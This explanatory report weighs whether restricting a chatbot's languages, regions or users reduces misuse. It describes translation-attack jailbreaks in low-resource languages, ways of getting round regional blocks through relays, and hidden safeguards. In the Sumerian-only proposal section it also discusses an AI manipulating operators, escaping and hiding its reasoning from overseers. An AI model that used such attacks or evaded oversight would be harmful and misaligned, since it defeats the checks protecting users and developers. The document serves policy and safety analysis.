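# Does restricting an AI system's interface language or audience reduce misuse?

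## What can be restricted, and whom it is meant to stop

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue it. A company runs the model on its own computers, and people reach it through a website, an app or an API (the connection through which other firms' software sends it requests). Because every request passes through the company's computers, the company can choose whom to serve and how. It can offer its menus in only a handful of languages, turn away customers in certain countries, or admit only people whose identity and purpose it has checked. One reason developers give for such limits is to prevent misuse, such as using the model to write malicious software, run a fraud or make a weapon.

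Whether a restriction reduces misuse depends on what it restricts and who is trying to get around it. It also depends on what would happen without the restriction, because the model already refuses many requests.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A model that has only been through pre-training, the first stage in which it learns from general text, will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025), this training usually treats every request as either safe or unsafe, and teaches the model to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. The paper calls the result brittle because the refusal depends on the intent apparent in the request. It proposes training on the safety of the answer instead, so that the model helps as far as it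 can without producing content that the developer's policy prohibits.

A model learns many languages in pre-training, but developers have built most safety training in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that year gave harmful answers more often in languages that were rarer in the training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the problem persists. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a model's behaviour in one language carries over to another. The safety gap is the difference in the rate of harmful answers between two languages.

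"Rare" here describes how much text exists in a language, not how many people speak it. Deng and colleagues classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. By this measure Vietnamese is high-resource, while Bengali, with some 285 million native speakers, is low-resource.

Many services add classifiers to a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests or outputs and block the response. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, screened requests for help with cyberattacks in two stages, according to SC Media. A probe looked for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works), and a classifier then evaluated whatever the probe had flagged.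 Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic also lists access controls and after-the-fact monitoring among its layers of protection.

Even the standing instructions that a company puts before each conversation affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas. Through the API, without such instructions, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless. On the claude.ai website, with them, 99.53% were. Both tests left out the classifiers and other protections that Anthropic adds in production, and the grading was deliberately strict. Still, the model gave harmful answers about eleven times as often through the API as on the website, so a single figure can't describe its safety in both settings.

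A jailbreak is a request worded or altered so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse. In a translation attack, which is one kind of jailbreak, the attacker translates a harmful request into another language, typically a low-resource one, and translates the answer back. This is relevant to policy because free translation services are enough to carry out the attack.

### Four things "language restriction" can mean

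Suppose a man in Ibadan has palm oil on a white shirt and asks Claude, in Yoruba, how to get it out.

Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists eleven options for the menus and buttons, and Yoruba is not among them. The same page notes that users can chat in any language whatever their menu setting, so Claude still accepts a question in Yoruba. It can probably answer well, too. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score, while Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0%. The harmful-request test in the Fable 5.1 system card covers seven languages and leaves out Yoruba, though this does not matter for a question about a shirt.

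So the language of the interface, the languages the system accepts, the languages the model can use and the languages in which the developer has tested its safeguards are four separate lists. In Claude's case they do not even nest:

| Language | Menus | Accepted in chat | Fable 5.2 score, relative to English | In the Fable 5.1 harmful-request test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | yes | 99.6% | yes |
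| German | yes | yes | 99.5% | no |
| Arabic | no | yes | 99.6% | yes |
| Yoruba | no | yes | 98.5% | no |

Only English, French, Hindi and Korean are both available as menu languages and included in the test. Anthropic may well test other languages without publishing the results, so a language's absence from the list doesn't prove a safety gap. Inclusion is also limited evidence of safety, because the system card pools the seven languages into a single figure, which doesn't show whether Hindi does worse than English.

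A developer could restrict any of the four, with quite different effects. Restricting the languages of the menus removes a convenience. OpenAI's developer platform has an English-only interface, but OpenAI tells its users that they can send requests in any language. ChatGPT's menus follow the language setting of the browser or device, according to OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*.

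To restrict the languages a system accepts, the developer needs a language gate, which is software that identifies the language of each request and rejects those not on a list. Stopping translation attacks and keeping out foreign fraudsters are different aims that are easy to confuse. A gate directly obstructs translation attacks, because they depend on leaving the well-guarded languages. It hardly hinders a foreign fraudster, who can write in English or translate requests into another listed language.

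Restricting the languages a model can use would mean keeping text in those languages out of its training, which would take them away from all users, including harmless ones. The list of tested languages marks the limits of what the developer knows, but it doesn't restrict what anyone can do. A cautious developer might accept only languages it has tested. That policy is coherent, but under the published list Claude would have to turn away German, Japanese and Spanish.

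### Limits by place, by person and by secrecy

Under a regional block, a provider refuses to serve people or companies located in, or controlled from, listed places. To get past it, a blocked user must appear to be somewhere else or find an intermediary who actually is. The intermediary may run a relay, a server that pools accounts and passes on requests, which hides the real user from the provider. Much of the enforcement therefore happens only after the provider learns of a breach. Anthropic, for example, says it may warn, suspend or cut off users who breach its regional policy.

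A rule about who may use a system can only be as precise as the check that enforces it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and a user's location doesn't establish it. Anthropic says it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, and that general access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

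Approved-user access, by contrast, admits only people or organisations the developer has checked. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model. Fable is available to everyone, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, which relaxes those safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An outsider who wants what Mythos offers has to pass the check under false pretences, get hold of an approved user's account, or jailbreak the public version. Because of that last route, when a developer offers the same model in both public and restricted versions, vetting users of the restricted version is only as effective as the public version's safeguards.

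Security through obscurity is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is, so an outsider only has to find this out to get past it. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind on requests about developing advanced language models, and users could not see when it was operating. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making a safeguard robust takes time, and a hidden one could aim more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic then called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised. Its revised system card describes a visible replacement, which hands such requests to another model. Anthropic expected the replacement to block more harmless requests, so secrecy had a benefit, but it could not be relied on to last because one person who works out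 a hidden rule can tell everybody else.

### Three kinds of misuser

Casual misusers make requests on impulse, out of curiosity or spite. A single refusal is often enough to stop them, and a sign-up form may be too.

Deng and colleagues also describe speakers of low-resource languages who ask a question in their own language and unintentionally get unsafe content because the safeguards are weaker there. Any account of the safety gap should include these users, but there is no need to restrict their access.

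The motivated but unskilled misuser wants a harmful result, lacks the expertise to get it alone and is willing to spend a few evenings trying. Deng and colleagues simulated roughly this person in their tests of deliberate attacks. They took the jailbreak text with the most votes on a public sharing site, left it in English, and combined it with harmful requests in other languages. This person can get past a language restriction almost as easily as they can translate a menu. They can also use a relay if somebody else runs it and sells access. A programme that examines applicants and their institutions is much harder for them to get past.

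Organised and funded misusers are intelligence services, criminal groups with paid staff, and companies that sell hacking services to governments. They can set up a front company, hire people in a permitted country, or bypass the provider by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's control.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a comparable scale in January 2024. Its lowest tier consists of less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, all with novice skills. The middle tier is organised crime, capable states and their suppliers, and the top tier is the most capable states. The scale leaves out casual misusers, who pose little cyber threat, and its two upper tiers both fall under this report's category of organised and funded actors. The boundaries between tiers also move. In a later assessment,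 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would make intrusion possible for a wider range of state and non-state actors.

Getting around any limit takes time, money, skill or a risk of exposure, and would-be misusers differ in how much of these they will accept and in what they stand to gain. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. For that danger, the person to stop is the motivated amateur, since a state laboratory already has its experts. In hacking, even professionals would benefit from access, because Mythos 5 is, by Anthropic's account, better than all but the most skilled human specialists at finding and exploiting software flaws.

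The number of people a restriction stops is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He said the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that about three quarters were believed to be the work of state-linked actors. These incidents are not a sample of AI misuse, and a list of frauds would surely look different. But a restriction that stopped every casual and unskilled attacker in Britain would not have prevented most of them.

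### What counts as success

A restriction reduces risk only if people do less harm with it in place, using whatever means they then have, than they would have done without it.

The number of users a restriction removes doesn't show whether it reduced misuse. A company that leaves a country of fifty million people may lose millions of customers without reducing misuse at all, if the few groups there that meant harm keep using its model through relays or switch to another firm's. Switching, known as displacement, is especially easy to miss because the misuse disappears from the company's own records.

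Researchers more often measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. This is a better guide to harm, but it can still mislead. The export order of June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested other models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the bypass harmless, but if its tests are right, the classifier greatly lowered the attack success rate while reducing harm very little.

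Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

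Harm is difficult to use as a measure because hardly anyone can observe it. Victims rarely know whether an attacker used a chatbot, and an attack that a restriction prevented leaves no trace. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a related difficulty for testers. The institute runs many safeguard evaluations, but turning their results into decisions remains a key challenge. An attack success rate helps estimate harm only when combined with some estimate of who would have made the request and what else they could have used.

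## The case for restricting access

Supporters of restricting access rely mostly on reasoning about who might misuse a system and what its developer can know beforehand, because harm from AI misuse is so hard to observe. They make four arguments, which concern different people and different dangers, so a reader can accept one and reject the other three.

### Offering only what the developer has tested

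A developer that has tested its safeguards only in English doesn't know how well they work in Bengali, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that they probably work worse. On this argument, the developer should leave Bengali out until it has done the tests. The argument rests on the lack of testing and doesn't assume that Bengali speakers are more likely to misuse the system. Waiting would also spare them harmful answers that they never asked for.

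Meta took this position with Llama, its open-weight model family. In the model card (a summary of a model's purpose, training and performance) that accompanies the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, Meta put every language but English out of scope and said it had tested the model only in English. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024 with eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta explains in the card for the smallest version, *Llama 3.1 8B*, that it trained the model on more languages than these, so the model may produce text in languages that do not meet Meta's "performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". Meta strongly discourages developers from building a chatbot in such a language unless they first train the model further and add their own controls.

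Even among the supported languages, this small model's performance varied widely. It scored about 62% in Spanish and 50% in Thai on a translated set of exam questions. Meta's model card has no comparable safety scores by language, so outsiders can't tell what the safety threshold was or by how much Thai exceeded it.

The list of supported languages also stayed short while the training data grew. Meta pre-trained the later Llama 4 on 200 languages, more than 100 of which had over a billion tokens (words or fragments of words) each. Yet Meta supports only twelve for text, and the Llama 4 card again lists the others as out of scope. The rule therefore excludes dozens of languages in which the model had plenty of training text.

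Anyone who downloads Llama can type in Bengali without Meta knowing. In practice, the clause makes developers who add a language responsible for ensuring that its use is safe. That is a sensible arrangement between a supplier and an honest customer, but it does nothing to stop someone who intends to misuse the model.

Google could go further with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, because Bard ran on Google's own computers. Slator's *Google Bard on Machine Translation* describes a trial of Bard when it supported only English, Japanese and Korean. When the testers tried other languages, Bard replied that it could respond only in "a subset of languages", so the limit applied to the languages it accepted, not just to its menus. The limit worked unevenly. Bard also refused to translate from Japanese into English, although it supported both, and it told the testers that it could translate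 between 133 languages.

Google widened access in three steps during 2023:

| Date | Places | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 | United States and United Kingdom | English |
| May 10 | over 180 countries and territories | English, Japanese, Korean |
| July 13 | European Union and Brazil added | over 40 |

When Google launched Bard in March, vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that the next critical step was to get feedback from more people. In May, Hsiao (2023) promised in *What's ahead for Bard* to maintain standards for quality and "local nuances" as Google added languages. *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced the July expansion and mentioned talks with experts, policymakers and privacy regulators. None of the three announcements mentions misuse.

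Some of the limits on Bard had causes other than concern about safety or misuse. Google had planned to launch Bard in the European Union in June, but Fortune (2023) reports that questions from Ireland's Data Protection Commission delayed it. The Asia Business Daily's *Google CEO Surprised by Taxi Ride in Korea* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said Google added Korean so early because it is very different from English and Korea is a dynamic country with advanced technology. Bard did not launch in Canada until 2024, although it had supported English, which most Canadians speak, from its first day.

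### Putting off the casual misuser

According to Pocket-lint, early users of Bard had to have a personal Google account, be at least 18, live in the United States or the United Kingdom, and join a waiting list. Google kept their conversations for up to three years.

These small barriers would not have deterred a patient criminal, but they can remove a larger share of the harmful users than of the harmless ones, even though everybody faces the same barriers. A person who wants to see whether a chatbot will write something vile expects a few minutes' amusement and may well give up on reaching a waiting list. Somebody who wants help with a job application has more to gain and is more likely to come back. Requiring an account also takes away some anonymity, which may matter more than the delay.

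The argument for restricting access works only where harmless users want access more than harmful users do. The opposite is probably true of fraud, because a fraudster who stands to make money will stay on a waiting list, while a pensioner who wants help with one letter may not bother.

An access requirement can also be too weak to deter anyone. Meta asks people to share their contact information before they download Llama 3.1 8B, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model, counted 1,566,554 downloads in one month. Many of those were presumably repeat downloads by software, so the figure doesn't measure how many people downloaded the model, but it gives little reason to think the form is much of an obstacle.

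### Keeping the service from hostile states and their companies

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover companies' ownership as well as their location (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Its terms already prohibited use in China and other unsupported regions, but companies from those regions kept gaining access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Under the new rule, an organisation may not use Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such regions. A software company in Singapore therefore loses access if a firm in Shenzhen owns it through a holding company in Luxembourg, even if none of the three has done anything wrong.

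Anthropic bases its argument on the laws these companies are subject to, not on their conduct. An authoritarian state can compel a company under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. Anthropic argues that the company would find this hard to resist wherever its offices are and whatever its staff prefer. With access to Claude, the company could build applications that end up serving that state's military and intelligence services. It could also use Claude to improve its own AI through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and then compete worldwide with American and allied firms.

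This argument is the hardest to answer with better safeguards, because neither danger requires a request that a model should refuse. An engineer tidying up a parts database for a drone manufacturer may send the same request as one who works for a chain of bakeries. A company can distil a model by asking it thousands of ordinary questions about mathematics. Safety training and classifiers act mainly on the content of a request, which is harmless in these cases, while the danger depends on who receives the answer.

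There are still good grounds for disagreeing with Anthropic's argument, because competition from a foreign company is not misuse in the way fraud is, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in preventing that competition. Anthropic would reply that the competition is itself a security matter, since the company wants "transformative AI capabilities" to advance democratic interests. Readers who don't share that aim can reject about half of the argument.

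Ownership is also a rough guide to danger. The rule excludes a toy company with a parent in Shenzhen, while an independently owned consultancy that quietly works for a foreign ministry of defence could pass the ownership test. Anthropic could defend the rule as the best available proxy, because it is easier to establish who owns a company than what the company intends. Whether the companies covered by the rule lose access depends on how well Anthropic enforces it and whether they can evade it.

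### Gaining time

In a staged release, the developer first gives a system to a few people, or publishes only part of it, and widens access later. Some faults appear only in use, and it is better to find them with thousands of users than with hundreds of millions. Pichai warned Google's employees in the week Bard opened that "things will go wrong" even though thousands of people had already tested the system (Prakash, 2023).

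Meta provided an unusually clear example four months later. It trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and released all except the 34-billion version. A footnote in *Llama 2* (2023) attributes the delay to a lack of time for sufficient red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its faults. Meta is very unlikely to have considered this model too powerful, since it released a larger one.

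Delay can also help people outside the company, but only if somebody uses the extra time. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software first.

Google expanded Bard from three languages to more than 40 in nine weeks, which raises the question of how much a developer can learn in that time. In its *Release updates* (2025), Google said that supporting English, Japanese and Korean had "helped us to learn how to launch languages responsibly". It may have, but expanding on that basis assumes that lessons from three high-resource languages apply to dozens of others. A developer that offered only what it had tested would need to check this assumption for each language.

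A staged release can make a developer less cautious. In March 2023, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk assessment by Gennai's own team, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Bard had reportedly given advice on scuba diving and on landing a plane that would probably have led to serious injury or death. Gennai and other senior leaders approved a "limited experimental launch", so the restriction became a reason to release a system that some staff thought was not ready.

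If Google would otherwise have waited another three months and then opened Bard to everyone, the limited launch gave some people access sooner and delayed it for others. The usual picture of staging, in which the developer holds back a finished product, leaves out this possibility. The limited launch may still have been the right decision, since a small launch exposes fewer people.

### A scientist that knows only Sumerian

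*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024), posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is often discussed, proposes an extreme form of language restriction. It would restrict the language of the AI itself, so that a system built for one narrow field, such as designing medicines, could not apply its abilities to anything else.

In this design, developers translate a large body of scientific writing into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia. They train a "scientist" model only on these translations and keep it in a secure environment. They then train a weaker model, the "reporter", whose only skill is translating Sumerian into English. The reporter translates texts about medical research and refuses all others, and the human operators may communicate with the scientist only through the reporter.

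Variengien expected this to help in two ways. A scientist model that tried to manipulate its operators would have to trick the reporter first. If it copied itself onto the internet, it would have difficulty manipulating anyone there, and it would leave traces, because Sumerian is unusual outside the study of ancient texts.

Sumerian suits the purpose because it has been extinct for about 4,000 years, has no known relatives and probably has fewer than a thousand fluent readers. Yet enough Sumerian literature and records survive that developers might be able to train a translation system on them. *Towards the First Machine Translation System for Sumerian Transliterations* (Punia, Schenk and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a first attempt at automatic translation into English. Variengien acknowledged that Latin or an invented language might work instead, and admitted spending only about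 two hours researching Sumerian.

The post also cites as a precedent the military use of Native American languages to conceal communications in both world wars. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those languages kept an enemy from understanding messages between people who both knew the language. Variengien wants to keep an AI system from addressing the people around it, and a capable system could learn their language from enough examples.

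Several commenters objected that the scientist could start to work out English from even a few texts in both languages, and that an escaped copy could use a translation program. The proposal itself requires somebody to build a good program for translating between English and Sumerian, because nobody could produce the training texts without one.

Commenters also pointed out that much of what makes an AI dangerous doesn't require Sumerian or any other human language. A model can do mathematics using only notation, and it can write computer code, which breaking into computers requires far more than conversation.

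Another objection is that the restriction could make oversight harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. If the reasoning were in Sumerian, they would have to rely on a translation that loses detail. One commenter, who otherwise liked the idea and suggested Welsh as an easier choice, thought this loss probably outweighed the benefit for any system that does most of its reasoning in writing, and that such a system should just use English. Someone replied that a slightly smarter reporter could answer questions about the reasoning, but the operators would then have to trust the reporter with much more than translation.

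These objections mostly concern an AI trying to escape or deceive, which is the danger the proposal mainly addresses. The Sumerian does little to stop a human misuser. A thief who stole the scientist model would need a translator, which would take some time, and an ordinary user would never see the language.

Unlike most safeguards, which block only what they recognise as harmful, the reporter blocks everything except one approved subject, so it doesn't have to anticipate each new kind of misuse. A company could put a similar filter in front of a model that speaks English. The filter would be much less useful against biological weapons, however, because research on dangerous pathogens is often medical research.

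### One layer among several

Variengien offered the Sumerian design as one more "cheese slice to stack", without vouching for it as it stood. The phrase refers to a common model in safety engineering, in which every barrier has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Meta takes a similar view of Llama 3.1, which it did not design to be used alone. It supplies separate safeguards for the model, including Llama Guard 3, which filters both requests and responses.

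On this moderate view, an imperfect restriction is justified if it stops some people whom the other layers would have missed, without burdening harmless users unreasonably. This is a stricter test than stopping some people, since the other layers might have stopped the same people anyway.

Suppose a hundred people want a model's help with a fraud, and its safeguards would stop ninety of them. A restriction on access then turns away fifty of the hundred. If those fifty include five of the ten who would have succeeded, only five people get help. If the safeguards would have stopped all fifty anyway, ten people still get help, and the restriction only inconveniences other users.

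A waiting list probably adds little to a model's safeguards, because many of the people who give up at a form would also give up at a refusal. Anthropic's ownership rule overlaps much less with the safeguards, since it applies to requests they aren't designed to block.

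## The case for stronger safeguards instead of access limits

Critics of access limits would rather put the same effort into safeguards, so that harmful requests fail regardless of who sends them or in what language. Some draw on computer security, where engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on an attacker's ignorance. Others argue that language limits are unfair because they take the system away from people who have done nothing wrong, when the developer could have protected them instead.

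### What makes a good secret

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Under the second, a cipher system must not require secrecy, and the enemy must be able to steal it "without causing trouble". Security then depends on the key, a short piece of information that determines how the cipher scrambles a message. Under the third, people must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it easily.

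Suppose an enemy captures one of an army's 500 identical cipher machines. If the army relied on keeping the design secret, it has to replace all 500, but if it relied on a secret key, it only has to send out a new key. Petitcolas concludes that every secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon based his theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) on the assumption that the enemy knows the system. He expected readers to call this unrealistic and gave two replies. First, an enemy who doesn't know which of three ciphers the sender used can treat that choice as part of the key and assign a probability to each cipher. Second, a sender must expect the enemy to find out even an entirely new system eventually.

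In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included "open design" among eight security principles. A mechanism's security should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than its design. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder added that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic.

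### How much secrecy a language provides

Shannon's first reply lets us treat a choice of language as a key and measure its strength, usually in bits. A secret with *N* equally likely values has log₂ *N* bits, so each additional bit doubles the number of values an attacker must consider. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of spoken languages at 7,139. A language chosen at random from these has 12.8 bits, compared with 128 for an ordinary encryption key.

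Saltzer and Schroeder considered a computer that tries a million passwords a second, and thought a four-letter password would hardly delay it. At the same speed, a language does worse:

| Secret | Possible values | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the world's languages | 7,139 | 12.8 | 0.007 seconds |
| Four-letter password | 456,976 | 18.8 | 0.5 seconds |
| 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | about 10²⁵ years |

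Nobody can send a chatbot a million requests a second, but an attacker rarely needs to guess its language, because ordinary software can identify most widely written languages from a short passage. A language gate depends on the same kind of software, so a developer can hardly assume that attackers lack it.

Even 12.8 bits overstates the attacker's uncertainty, because it treats every language as equally likely. An attacker who thinks there is a 90% chance that a system works in English, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, faces only about 1.7 bits of uncertainty. A company that sells an English-language chatbot also advertises the language, so in Shannon's terms its system has only one possible key and therefore no secrecy.

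A language is also one of the hardest secrets to replace. If fraudsters can write excellent English, a developer can't switch its customers to Finnish. It also can't give each customer a different language and cancel any that are stolen, as it can with passwords. This counts against any design that relies on an obscure language for protection, including Variengien's Sumerian proposal.

Kerckhoffs's principle counts for less against a language gate, because the gate need not be secret. A gate that accepts only English works the same way after everyone learns the rule. Its weakness is that it has no equivalent of a secret key, so anyone with a translation program can satisfy the rule. The gate may still reduce the developer's work, since the safeguards then have to hold in one language instead of thousands, and this is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

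### Limits that do not depend on ignorance

There is no general argument in computer security against restricting who may use a system, and two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles support doing so. Under "least privilege", every user should have only the access needed for the job. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it.

Their argument for the second principle is that mistakes are easier to notice when a system admits only those on a list, because a mistake will usually shut out somebody who should have access, and that person will complain. If the system instead admits everyone except those on a list, a mistake will usually let in somebody who should be kept out, and nobody may notice. By this reasoning, a language restriction that lists the languages it accepts is safer than one that lists those it rejects, and approved-user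 access is safer than a regional block, which admits everyone outside the listed places. The developer can also publish the rule for approval without helping outsiders get around it, because they would still need an approved account.

Saltzer and Schroeder also accepted that protection can come from outside the computer, such as from "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences", and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. But they held that if a system's controls only prevent mistakes, it is wrong to say that they provide any security, even though they may ensure that anyone who breaches them does so on purpose. Meta's list of supported languages for Llama, which Meta cannot enforce after a download, fits this description.

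In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it is risky and can create false confidence. They say decades of experience show that closed designs tend to become weaker. They accept the usual defence of secrecy, that it can help as an extra layer. If a developer builds the best defences available and then doesn't explain them, attackers may have more trouble because they must first work out what they are facing.

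It is hard to calculate how much protection a secret layer adds. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested comparing the effort needed to get around a mechanism, which they called the work factor, with the attacker's resources. The work factor is easy to compute for a password, but they thought it very difficult to estimate reliably for a mechanism that fails only when somebody stumbles on a flaw. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 was of this second kind, so nobody could have said in advance how long users would take to work it out.

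### What openness has taught computer security

Hall and colleagues ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They write about transparency in AI generally and don't discuss limits on languages or users, but their lessons apply fairly directly to such limits.

Hall and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a system does not protect against. Security engineers write a threat model, which sets out which attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. AI researchers, they find, have done more to define what their systems guarantee than to describe what those guarantees leave out. A developer following this advice would publish a list of the languages in which it had tested its safeguards and say that it promised nothing in the others.

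The same history also supports inviting outsiders to look for faults. Many software companies now pay people who report flaws, and researchers routinely publish attacks after giving the company time to fix the flaws. Companies used to threaten such researchers. Hall and colleagues see the AI industry repeating that pattern, since the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the necessary research. Excluding a language makes the problem worse, because Yoruba speakers, for example, are best placed to notice that a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Yoruba.

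In the longer version of their paper, Hall and colleagues add that the vulnerability is the flaw, not a published attack that exploits it. Hiding a flawed system doesn't prevent a malicious person from finding the flaw. If safety training is weak in Bengali, removing Bengali from the interface's language menu doesn't fix the weakness, and a translation attack may still exploit it.

Hall and colleagues use the example of anonymised data to illustrate the value of published attacks. Companies including AOL and Netflix released records of their users' activity with the names removed, and researchers then identified some of those users. Hall and colleagues credit these demonstrations with changing practice, as organisations now seem less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it.

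Still, Hall and colleagues find that the comparison with security fails in places. Developers often train AI systems to score well on a measure that stands in for the real goal, and publishing that measure can make it easier to game. The researchers know of no good parallel in security, where a sound design should stay secure after it is published. A classifier that screens requests may have this problem, because an attacker who knows exactly how it scores them can look for harmful requests that score well. This is a reason to keep some details private, even in a system that outsiders can test.

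### When there is nothing to patch

The case for openness depends on somebody being able to repair the flaw. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that this condition often isn't met in AI. The paper is about whether to publish research, and it followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. Critics of the delay had borrowed arguments from computer security, including that security through obscurity doesn't work.

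Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers and defenders by different amounts in different fields. The balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a fix exists, and how quickly the fix can reach everyone who needs it. In software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and a website can apply it for all its users at once.

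In other fields, publishing research does much less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed that a person with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. The main remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to eliminate. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

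They also expect publication to be most helpful to people who can use the knowledge but can't discover it themselves. These people resemble the motivated but unskilled misusers whom a vetting programme is meant to stop.

A safety gap in a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, is much like a flaw in a website, because the developer can retrain the model or add a classifier and every user gets the repaired version. Anthropic did roughly this after the Amazon report on Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the gap for every user, because copies of the old version remain in use. So openness about safety gaps is well justified for hosted models and less so for open-weight ones.

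Updating a model can't prevent harm from output that someone already has. If a fraudster has used the model to write a thousand persuasive letters, no update will protect the pensioners who receive them. When a safeguard can't distinguish the fraudster's request from an honest one, limiting who may send it could be the only protection. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument therefore gives some support to access limits, although they never discuss them.

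### Protecting every language

The fairness argument for stronger safeguards concerns people who speak less protected languages. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), people in the Global South often use models whose safety filters developers designed in English. They write in low-resource languages or mix two languages in one message, as many speakers of Hindi and English do. When the filters fail, the harm falls mostly on already marginalised communities. Limiting these communities' access would protect them from harmful answers but also deny them useful ones.

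Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, tried to measure the neglect. They collected nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops on language technology whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with the safety of language models. They sorted the rest by language:

| Year | English only | At least one other language | Share with another language |
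|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
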